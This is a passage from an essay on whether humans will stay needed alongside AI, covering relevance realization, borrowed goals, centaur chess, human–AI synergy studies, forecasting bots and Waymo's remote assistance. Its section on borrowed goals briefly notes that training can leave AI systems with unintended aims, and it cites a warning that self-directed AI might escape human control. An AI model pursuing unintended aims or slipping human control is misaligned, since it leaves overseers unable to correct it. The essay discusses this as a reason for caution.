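They also say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, whereas an organism's actions depend partly on its own history. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion replied that memory gives language models such a history. Their training leaves a lasting record in billions of adjustable numbers, and they can also refer back to earlier parts of a conversation. Two models can therefore respond quite differently to the same input.

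### Picking out what matters

Anyone who wants to solve a problem must first decide which facts are relevant to it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that algorithms cannot do this on their own. They call the ability to pick out what matters *relevance realization*, and hold that every organism has it. What matters depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. Water is like thick syrup to a microscopic paramecium, which has to drill its way through, while a porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body.

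They argue that trying to compute relevance leads to an endless regress. To search for a solution, a program must first determine where to search, which requires another search, and so on. Rules of thumb do not help, because choosing the right rule requires having already identified the relevant features of the situation. Relevant things also have no property in common, so no general definition could determine what is relevant.

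An organism would face the same regress if it had to justify every choice of what to notice. Jaeger explains that a bacterium avoids this regress because evolution gave it mechanisms that tell nutrients from toxins. It does not work out why sugar is relevant. Training could give a machine similar habits of attention, so it would not have to calculate where to look each time. A language model asked how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase will usually discuss the width of the stairs and ignore the colour of the sofa.

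The regress makes it unlikely that anyone could write down a theory of relevance that covers every situation. But people manage without such a theory, and they often overlook what matters. A machine would only need to notice what matters as reliably as they do. The games of ARC-AGI-3, at which GPT-6 Astra did so well, require some of this ability. Jaeger could fairly object that the games are small worlds. That objection is less convincing for a city street, where a driverless taxi has to deal with whatever appears.

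Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues allow that an algorithm could superficially mimic relevance realization. Roli and colleagues go further and consider whether any test could tell a sophisticated imitation from the real thing. If none could, they admit, their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their theory explains more about organisms than its rivals do, including how organisms repair themselves. This may be a good reason to accept the theory as biology, but it gives an employer no reason to think the imitation would do the job worse.

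### Whether the limit applies to every machine

Jaeger makes some absolute claims in the 2023 paper, such as that language models will never set their own goals. His main conclusion is more cautious. He considers true AGI extremely unlikely "in the current algorithmic framework of AI research".

The same paper discusses *artificial autopoiesis*. Jaeger accepts that a computer can simulate some self-making processes, and points out that researchers have done so with programs that rewrite their own rules. He doubts that a simulation could capture everything a living thing might do. To have goals of its own in his sense, an artificial system would also have to make its own physical parts. He names three obstacles:

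- Nobody knows what kind of computer design would give rise to goals of its own.
- Hardware and software would have to merge, as they do in cells, without losing the flexibility that makes computers useful.
- Engineers would need materials that are far easier to reshape than those they have now.

Jaeger thinks nobody will overcome these obstacles soon, and perhaps nobody ever will. He predicts that if anyone does create AGI, it will come from a biology laboratory. Roli and colleagues likewise suggest that robots built from living cells might escape the limit. In his 2026 essay *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger adds that life could exist in chemistries very different from ours, though today's metal and silicon are probably too rigid for it.

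So the limit applies only to software on computers of today's general design. Penrose similarly conceded that a device might use the same undiscovered physics as the brain. Even if Jaeger is right about digital computers, people might not always be needed, because some other artificial system might set its own goals.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, criticises the general claim that living things are not machines. He complains in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that its supporters seldom say whether they mean twentieth-century machines, present ones or anything engineers might ever build. He also asks why only evolution, which works by trial and error, should be able to make minds. Engineers can use trial and error too, and combine it with deliberate design. Levin does not oppose the biological tradition to which Jaeger belongs. He attributes goals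 and preferences to cells and tissues, and thinks that simple machine metaphors fail for engineered systems as well as living ones.

The machines Jaeger means in *The Cyborg Myth* are physical systems whose functions could be simulated perfectly by a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. He argues that connecting computers in networks or putting them in robots makes no difference, since people still supply the hardware and the basic rules. He also relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no formal model can capture all of an organism's possible future behaviour. Jaeger compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

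Even if Rosen was right, an incomplete model of a cell could still reproduce much of what a cell does, as Jaeger agrees. An AI system also need not be a model of a cell. Rosen's result would limit AI only if the behaviour missing from every model included something that a particular job requires, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Borrowed goals

For many purposes, it hardly matters whose goal a system serves. A locksmith can open a stranger's front door without the stranger's help, even though she has no interest of her own in getting into the house. Similarly, a machine could have complete task autonomy without any goal autonomy.

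In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe agency as a set of seven abilities that come in degrees, including planning, learning from results and acting without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light has a little agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A driverless taxi has rather more, because once its passenger has chosen the destination, the car chooses the route and makes safety decisions too quickly to consult anyone.

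Jaeger believes that people have to do more than give an algorithm a goal. P2P Foundation's *Comparison of Organism and Algorithmic Capabilities* reprints a blog post in which he writes of algorithms: "Living beings will always have to frame their problems for them." If that were true, a person would have to keep turning even the vaguest instructions into precise tasks. But the claim rests on the arguments about affordances and relevance, and AI systems already do some of this framing. A user can tell a coding agent that a website is slow, and the agent will look for the cause, decide what to change and check whether the change helped.

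People may need to state a broad enough goal only once. If someone told a system to keep a town's drinking water safe, it would have work for as long as the town existed. It would have to set itself many smaller goals, such as replacing a pipe or testing for a new pollutant. Similarly, trustees of a charitable trust can pursue its founder's purpose for centuries after the founder's death.

The purpose of a trust may have been clear in 1700 but make little sense today, because circumstances have changed. The trustees then have to reinterpret it, and they can draw on their own sense of what is worthwhile. A machine might do this badly, or do it competently but in a way the founder would have hated. Because people care about the result, they have good reason to keep reviewing the goals they have given to machines, even though the machines might carry on without them.

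If the machines were meant to serve people, people would also have to keep saying what they want, because their wants change. This role is permanent, but it is closer to a customer's than a colleague's. A couple who tell an architect they now need a third bedroom are not helping to design the house. A machine could learn a lot about people's wants by watching what they choose, though some wants become clear only when someone asks.

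Machines may also form final goals of their own. Chai and Railton observe that people currently set most of the goals of AI systems, but say that this is "not inherent in the general idea of agency". Animals and people revise even their final goals, which helps them adapt when conditions change. An engineer could build a system that proposes new goals, tries them out and keeps some. Jaeger would object that these goals were still borrowed, because the engineer supplied the procedure for choosing them. The same objection seems to apply to people, whose ways of choosing came from evolution and upbringing. Training can also leave a system with aims that its makers never intended, so a goal that comes from outside a system may not have been chosen by any person.

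Whether anyone should build such a system is a separate question. Roli and colleagues warn that an AGI that chose its own goals might be beyond human control, which would defeat the purpose of making useful technology. Jaeger wants people to treat algorithms as tools and to keep responsibility for what the tools do. These are reasons not to let machines set their own goals, and they would be strongest if Jaeger were wrong and machines could do so.

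### Power, chips and repair

AI also depends on people's physical work. It runs on electricity, cooling systems and chips that eventually fail. People mine the metals, build the factories, lay the cables and replace broken parts. If everyone stopped doing this work, today's AI systems would soon stop too.

AI systems will always need energy and materials, because every physical thing that does work needs them. Living things need them too. Jaeger stresses that a cell must take in food and energy from outside, although it makes its own parts. People cannot live without plants or the organisms that feed on them. Most people in cities also depend on strangers for water, food and medicine, and a patient with a pacemaker depends on the people who made it. These people can still do their jobs and set their own goals.

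A principled limit would require the stronger claim that only people can supply what the machines need. Jaeger comes closest to arguing this in *The Cyborg Myth*, where he considers the suggestion that software could run the factory that makes its hardware. He replies that something must first make the factory's machines, that something else must make the machines that make those, and that this chain eventually leads back to people.

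But the chain can close into a loop. Lathes and milling machines already make parts for new lathes and milling machines. If a group of machines could make and install replacements for every machine in the group, people would be needed to start it but not to keep it going. In Jaeger's own account, the cell avoids the regress this way, because its enzymes collectively produce one another. Like the machines, each cell alive today was started by something outside itself, through the division or fusion of earlier cells.

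In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. His design has two parts: a builder, which can make any machine from a coded description, and a copier, which duplicates descriptions. Given a description of the whole machine, the builder makes a second builder and copier. The copier then gives the new machine its own copy of the description, so it can repeat the process. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas reports that a machine based on von Neumann's idea copied itself on a computer screen in 1994. He takes this as support for the view that life is a kind of computation. One can reject that view and still accept that self-copying involves no logical contradiction.

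Unlike a machine simulated on a screen, however, a real one would need copper, spare parts and an entire industrial economy to supply them. Advanced chips require extremely pure materials and equipment from many specialised firms, each with suppliers of its own. Automating most of this would not make machines independent, because a single missing part can stop a production line. Much of the work also takes place in awkward surroundings, such as flooded cable tunnels, where robots still struggle. These difficulties could keep people necessary for a long time.

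AI systems currently depend on people for mining, building and repair, but no known principle prevents machines from doing these tasks. A single AI system would not have to do them all. No single person can make a computer from raw materials, so people divide up the work, and machines could do the same.

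## Chess and the value of human–machine teams

The arguments so far claimed that machines lack something essential. Many people who expect humans to keep working with machines have a more practical reason: the two may do better together than either would alone. For years the best evidence for this came from chess. By the mid-2000s chess programs, called *engines*, played better than almost anyone, but people who consulted engines could still beat engines that played by themselves.

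### Kasparov's lesson

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year, in León, Spain, he tried a format he called "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a PC during the game. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten his opponent, the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. Both could now rely on a machine to catch tactical blunders, so Kasparov's superior calculation no longer gave him an advantage.

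In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. But the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and four engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. If *d* is the difference between two players' ratings, the weaker player can expect to score

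1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. For a difference of 1,000, that is about three points in 1,000 games.

Kasparov attributed the result to the amateurs' skill at making their engines look deeply into positions. He concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" could beat a strong computer, or a strong player who used a machine less well. The example soon spread beyond chess. The economist Tyler Cowen discussed it at length in *Average Is Over* (2013), and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT also wrote that people with computers played better than computers alone.

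### When people stopped adding strength

Cowen soon wondered whether this was still true. His blog post, Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), lists four things that a person could do for an engine:

- steer its search towards promising moves
- notice where several engines disagree, and make them look again
- decide when a move deserves more time
- prepare a trap in an opening that the opposing engine is known to play.

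Most of these became harder as engines improved. Engines still disagreed, but a person had to look deeper to find a serious disagreement. Knowing which engine to trust also became harder once none had obvious weaknesses.

The less time players had, the earlier people stopped being useful to the team. By 2013, people had not helped in very fast games for some years. Some of the players Cowen cited thought people no longer helped in 90-minute games either, but still did in correspondence chess, which allowed about a day for each move.

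In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) estimated chess ratings from the quality of players' moves. They rated the human–machine teams in the 2007 and 2008 freestyle finals at about 3106, and strong engines of the time, playing alone, at about 2985. At those ratings, the teams could expect to score two-thirds of the points against the engines. By 2013 the best engines alone had reached 3083, and Regan and colleagues wrote that the teams' advantage "does not survive to today".

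This comparison is not decisive, because it compares 2008 teams with 2013 engines, and a 2013 team could have used the newer engines too. The original advantage is also uncertain. It shrinks from 121 points to 56 if one counts only the first 60 moves of each game. The estimate also relied on Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves, and many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which may have biased the estimate in their favour. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a data page from the same research, used a different engine to evaluate the moves. In that analysis, the teams chose the evaluating engine's top move more often than engines alone did, but their average errors were no smaller.

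Human-led teams were still winning freestyle events in 2014. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* reports that Anson Williams and a group of helpers came first among 30 entrants that April.

A better test came in 2017, when a tournament with $20,000 in prizes let unaided engines compete against people who used engines. A competitor called Ozymandias calculated ratings after 20 rounds in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. Excluding an entrant who had played only once, an engine called Zor led with 2600, and the best person using engines had 2589. A player with an 11-point lead would be expected to score about 51.6 points in 100 games, and the ratings were already corrected for most mouse slips and lost connections. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought that people with engines were slightly stronger, but called the gap in performance "negligible". Another player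 disagreed, saying that comparing several engines still helped to find promising attacks.

Programs have since taken over some of this work too. Freestyle players used to choose between engines that gave conflicting advice. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the choice of engine matters again, because the leading engines work on different principles, but that a program now makes the choice. A better process can still improve a machine's play, as Kasparov said, but a person no longer has to carry it out.

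### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the rules let them use engines, so if people could still improve on an engine's play, it would be in correspondence chess.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes an earlier game in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). The engines of the time recommended castling, because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the extra pawn would be useless, since his opponent could set up a blockade and draw. He moved a rook instead and won. The difference between castling and the rook move lay further ahead than the engines could calculate.

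Engines based on neural networks have closed most of these gaps, in Edwards's view. Over the years, champions have needed fewer and fewer wins:

- Hans Berliner won the 5th championship with 12 more wins than losses.
- Leonardo Ljubicic won the 28th with four wins and twelve draws, according to The Washington Times (2016). In Fischer's interview *Better than an engine* (2016), Ljubicic still explained how people could use engines to outplay engines.
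- Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins resulted from a clerical error.
- Ten players shared the 33rd, which ended in August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws in 136 games. The other ten games counted as wins only because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, had died.

The organisers wanted 17 players for the next final but found only 15 who were qualified and willing. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now draws.

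So many draws show that hardly anyone can now beat an opponent who has a good engine. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play well, and good play leaves few mistakes for a person to correct. But the draws do not prove that people contribute nothing. In one game of his championship, Edwards had a long-term plan that needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but the opponent can claim a draw after 50 such moves.

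### When a person can improve on a better machine

A person who reviews a better machine's decisions can improve the results only if the person is sometimes right when the machine is wrong and can tell when that happens. Edwards met both conditions when he refused to castle. Engines were known to handle blockades badly, so an experienced player could guess when to distrust the engine.

Suppose that a machine gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a person working alone gets 80 right. The person would have avoided 6 of the machine's 10 mistakes, but would have been wrong in 16 of the cases that the machine gets right. They therefore disagree 22 times. The joint score depends on which of these disagreements the person decides to override:

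| What the person does | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the machine's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides when fairly confident | 12 | 4 | 8 | 86 |
| Overrides at every disagreement | 22 | 6 | 16 | 80 |
| Overrides only when the machine is wrong | 6 | 6 | 0 | 96 |

The fairly confident person scores 86, which is less than the 90 the machine would have scored alone, though it is better than 80 and may feel like successful teamwork.

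In general, let *m* be the share of decisions that the machine gets right, *r* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The joint score is then

*m* + (1 − *m*)*r* − *mw*

The person improves the result only if *r*/*w* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). If the machine is right 90% of the time, *r* must be more than nine times *w*. The fairly confident person corrects 4 of 10 mistakes and spoils 8 of 90 right answers, so *r* is only 4.5 times *w*. If the machine improves to 98%, *r* must be more than 49 times *w*. The person may be as skilled as before, but now has to find two mistakes in 100 answers.

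This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A person who spoils several minor decisions might still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses experiments that show the same pattern. People received advice from an AI system that was right 73% of the time. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the advice, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. When identifying birds in photographs, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

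### Experiments with people and AI

*Human–AI synergy* means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Many studies test only whether people do better with AI than without it, which can show that the AI helps the person. When the AI is better than the person, only synergy shows that the person also helps the AI.

In the same 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

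The average combines gains and losses. When the person alone was better than the AI, the combination outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. People sometimes accepted bad advice and sometimes ignored good advice.

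The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner. In creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it did 0.19 standard deviations better. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to be sure that the gain was real, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often mixes inspiration with the routine work of filling in details, so each partner can do a different part.

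Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. This time AI agents searched for the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Without the outlying experiments, the difference was 0.20.

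The second study found much the same pattern with newer systems. But its comparison with AI alone used only 54 experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. It also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. Many of the experiments therefore probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026, which would leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

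These averages may underestimate what practised teams can do. Freestyle players had years to learn their engines' weaknesses, while participants in an experiment may be using an AI system for the first time. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) points out another difficulty: human teammates can discover one another's strengths by talking, but this doesn't work with a neural network that cannot explain its decisions.

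People might also do better if they divided the work with the AI instead of reviewing all its answers. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better, though this does not prove that the division was the cause. The approach has had little testing, as the 2024 analysis included only three experiments in which researchers assigned separate parts of the task in advance. If machine time is scarce, comparative advantage may make it worth employing even a person who is worse than the AI at every part of the task, but this is an economic reason and does not improve the result.

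### Forecasting

Machines are catching up with people in forecasting much later than they did in chess. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams are equally accurate. According to Metaculus, the bots were 11.3 points behind in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025, with no clear trend between those quarters.

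The gap then narrowed quickly. From January to May 2026, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 questions, and the professionals still won narrowly, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench by July.

Open competitions also suggest that people and AI systems are about level at forecasting. In one round of the Metaculus Cup, which both can enter, people took the first two places and an AI system came third, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten article *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The article also reports that a few of the best human forecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots. Because luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions, Alexander called the result a statistical dead heat, and he thought the interim standings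 of the summer 2026 cup confirmed this.

Even when people and bots forecast equally well, a mixed team might beat both. Forecasts are numbers, so a team can average them without knowing which forecaster is right. Suppose a machine predicts 1,040 visitors at a museum next Saturday, a person predicts 940, and 1,000 turn up. The machine is wrong by 40 and the person by 60, but their average, 990, is wrong by only 10.

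Combining a person's forecast with a machine's works when the two make different mistakes. Suppose that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that the person's errors are typically twice as large as the machine's. Giving the person's forecast some weight will still help, as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.5.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found some evidence for this in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). Two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, made better forecasts after they saw the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result does not show that people would improve the best bots of late 2026.

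A second machine that makes different mistakes can also improve an average of forecasts, just as freestyle chess players consulted several engines. Including a person in the average helps only while that person knows or notices something that the available machines miss. That could remain true for some time, for example on questions about a small town whose mayor the forecaster knows.

People could improve on chess engines' play only for a time. Their help stopped being useful in the fastest games well before 2013, but they could still find winning ideas in correspondence chess for years afterwards. Forecasting is at an earlier stage of this process, and creative work may be at an even earlier one. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so engines could improve by playing millions of games against themselves. Where success is harder to measure, it may take much longer before human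 help stops being useful. Cowen imagined someone who spends thirteen years helping a computer to read medical scans, taking longer each year to improve on its answer until they can no longer do so.

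## Driverless taxis and the people who assist them

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in many American cities, with people advising them remotely. Economists once gave driving as an example of work that computers could not take over. Unlike the rules of chess, the rules of a street can change overnight, for example when a road crew puts out cones.

The leading operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In November 2018 its chief executive, John Krafcik, told a Wall Street Journal conference that "autonomy always will have some constraints", as Jalopnik's *Autonomous Cars Should Be Ready for Snow Just in Time* reported. According to Bloomberg News' *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018), he did not foresee a day when cars would drive in all weather without some "user interaction". Waymo was about to launch a paid service, so he had good commercial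 reasons to promise more.

### Level 4 and Level 5

The engineering organisation SAE International ranks cars by how much of the driving they do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, explains the higher levels in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026):

- *Level 2*: a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.
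- *Level 3*: under set conditions the car needs no constant supervision, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over when the car asks.
- *Level 4*: under set conditions the car does all the driving, and nobody has to supervise it.
- *Level 5*: the car can do this under all conditions. No such car exists yet.

Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, which means they drive themselves only under set conditions. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*, which can specify particular districts, types of road and weather. Level 5 has no such restrictions, although SAE's standard only requires a car to handle conditions that a competent human driver could manage. Level 5 is the equivalent of general autonomy within driving.

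Krafcik gave two reasons for doubting that cars would reach Level 5. At the conference he said that the work was "really, really hard" and that engineers discover many of the problems only by trying. In an interview with CNN Business the same month, he called Level 5 a somewhat unreasonable expectation, and an unnecessary one, because people so rarely drive from San Francisco to Santiago in Chile. Neither reason identifies anything a machine could never do, so his "always" was an experienced engineer's judgement rather than an argument for a limit in principle.

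He also marvelled in that interview at how well people drive with only two eyes and a few mirrors. This counts against the idea that machines can never drive as well as people, because it shows that driving does not require extraordinary equipment. Anyone who thinks no machine could ever match a human driver would have to point to something in the brain that engineers cannot reproduce or replace.

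Even if driverless taxis could never operate in some conditions, passengers would not necessarily need human drivers. If a taxi does not run in a blizzard, its passengers can wait for the weather to clear. They need a human driver only if a person could make the trip safely when the car could not.

### The safety record

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By September the company had nearly 4,000 cars, according to Infobae. In November it operated in 15 metropolitan areas and provided more than half a million trips a week.

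Crashes per mile alone don't give a fair comparison between these cars and human drivers, because people often don't report minor scrapes, while Waymo has to report many minor collisions to the federal government. In about 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. The company therefore focuses its comparisons on more serious crashes, such as those that injure someone.

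The company takes the human crash rate from police records in the same cities, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It then raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police.

In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers at the IIHS used a different method. They read companies' accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met this standard or might have. Their injury-crash rates for Waymo's cars and for human drivers are both much lower than the rates Waymo calculated, but the difference between the cars and human drivers is nearly the same.

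| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, the human crash rate would fall to about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The choice of streets can change the human rate more. For San Francisco, Waymo puts it at 6.71, while Teoh and colleagues, who counted the whole urban area, put it at 1.27.

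Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%), counting crashes of every severity that people would probably report. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. In Austin, their crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate does not make the cars "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, so fewer people could be injured. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough mileage data.

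Infobae also reports that other critics object to comparing cars that have expensive sensors with an average that includes older cars. They say the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters when judging whether the software drives better than a person would in an equally well-equipped car, but less when judging whether a taxi needs a driver, since the sensors are part of the machine.

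### How a car gets help

*Remote assistance* is advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless car, which keeps doing the driving. Waymo explained its system in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), and again in a February 2026 letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the practice. Markey's office published the letter in the same file as Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the answers of a company that runs driverless trucks. A typical request goes like this:

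1. The car encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual arrangement of cones, and sends a request. It may ask even when it could confidently go on without an answer.
2. The system passes the request to an available agent who has the training for it. Agents do not watch the cars continuously.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
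4. The agent answers a question, such as which lane the cones close, asks the car to use a particular lane, or suggests a path.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

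This usually takes seconds, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an agent responds. A signal takes about 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and a centre in the US, and 0.25 seconds if the centre is in the Philippines. That delay could be dangerous if the agent were steering, but it hardly affects advice about which lane is closed by cones.

If the car loses its connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over. Aurora's trucks do much the same when nobody answers. If a Waymo car stops and cannot continue, the company may send someone to drive it away.

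A specialised American team deals with collisions, towing and the police. But during a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it to a parking garage. The officer took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

The rule that remote workers only advise has exceptions. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at two miles an hour, though as of February the company had used it only in training. Tesla told Markey in a letter that its remote operators may, as a last resort, drive a car at up to ten miles an hour.

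### How much one agent could do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. The company had 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent on duty, and they drove more than four million miles a week. The agents were on duty for a total of about 11,760 hours a week (70 agents × 168 hours), so the cars drove about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty.

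If the cars average 15 miles an hour, which is only a guess, the 340 miles they cover for each hour an agent works represent about 23 hours of driving. At that speed, the whole week's mileage would take nearly 6,700 drivers working 40 hours each, while keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 people working the same hours.

The figures are not enough to work out how often the cars request help. If each of the 70 agents received one request an hour, the fleet would make one request every 340 miles. If each agent handled 120 an hour, spending 30 seconds on each and never taking a break, the fleet would make one about every three miles.

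*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help. Waymo wrote that the number is a trade secret and would reveal little about how well its cars drive, though it said that requests per mile have fallen considerably. In 2025 the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that the agents were assisting the cars remotely, not driving them.

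A growing fleet could require more agents even if its cars needed help less often per mile. If the fleet drove ten times as many miles and needed help a fifth as often per mile, it would require about twice as many agents.

Markey's staff also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants abroad. Those assistants make up about half of its agents and need only a Philippine driving licence. Some companies did not state their average delays, and the others reported averages of about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. No federal standard sets an acceptable delay for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the national road-safety regulator to investigate and began work on a bill.

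The report from Markey's office argues that if cars pull over when they lose contact, they must depend on human guidance. They do depend on it to finish some trips. But a car that can stop safely by itself does not need a human agent to prevent a crash at that moment, and the companies' claims are mostly about safety.

### Whether the assistants are drivers

Phil Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo's description hides part of what the agents do. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that someone who tells a car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving. The company says an agent's advice is only one input among several, but Koopman replies that the same is true of the accelerator pedal in a modern car. In his view, a Waymo arguably drops to Level 2 while it requests help and returns to Level 4 afterwards.

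The newsletter Changing Lanes takes the opposite view. It compares the agent to the friend a quiz contestant phones for help. The contestant hears the friend's opinion but still chooses the answer, and the car likewise decides what to do with the agent's advice.

This comparison works when the car can check an agent's input against its sensors. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the car sends a query about the colour of a traffic light, its software may have failed to identify the colour, which leaves little to check the answer against. A person who supplies that fact has contributed to the driving, even without touching the controls.

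Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's report describes a case that casts doubt on this. Federal accident investigators found that an agent gave a Waymo incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The car made the final decision but did not catch the agent's mistake.

The people who assist driverless taxis make suggestions, and the car decides whether to follow them. This reverses the usual arrangement with a human in the loop, in which the machine proposes and the person decides. The car also flags the cases in which it is unsure, whereas a chess player who reviewed an engine's moves had to guess which ones were wrong. Flagging uses very little human time, but it offers no protection when the car is confident and wrong.

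### The failures of 2026

Most of Waymo's well-known failures in 2026 involved temporary conditions that overrode the ordinary road layout. The company had already recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It also recalled more than 3,000 cars over software that let some of them drive into standing water. In San Francisco, cars shut down during a power cut.

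Driving through freeway construction zones was the hardest problem to fix. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars in Arizona and California failed to recognise closed ramps and work zones. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his taxi drove past construction signs and flashing lights, then sped up while police pursued it.

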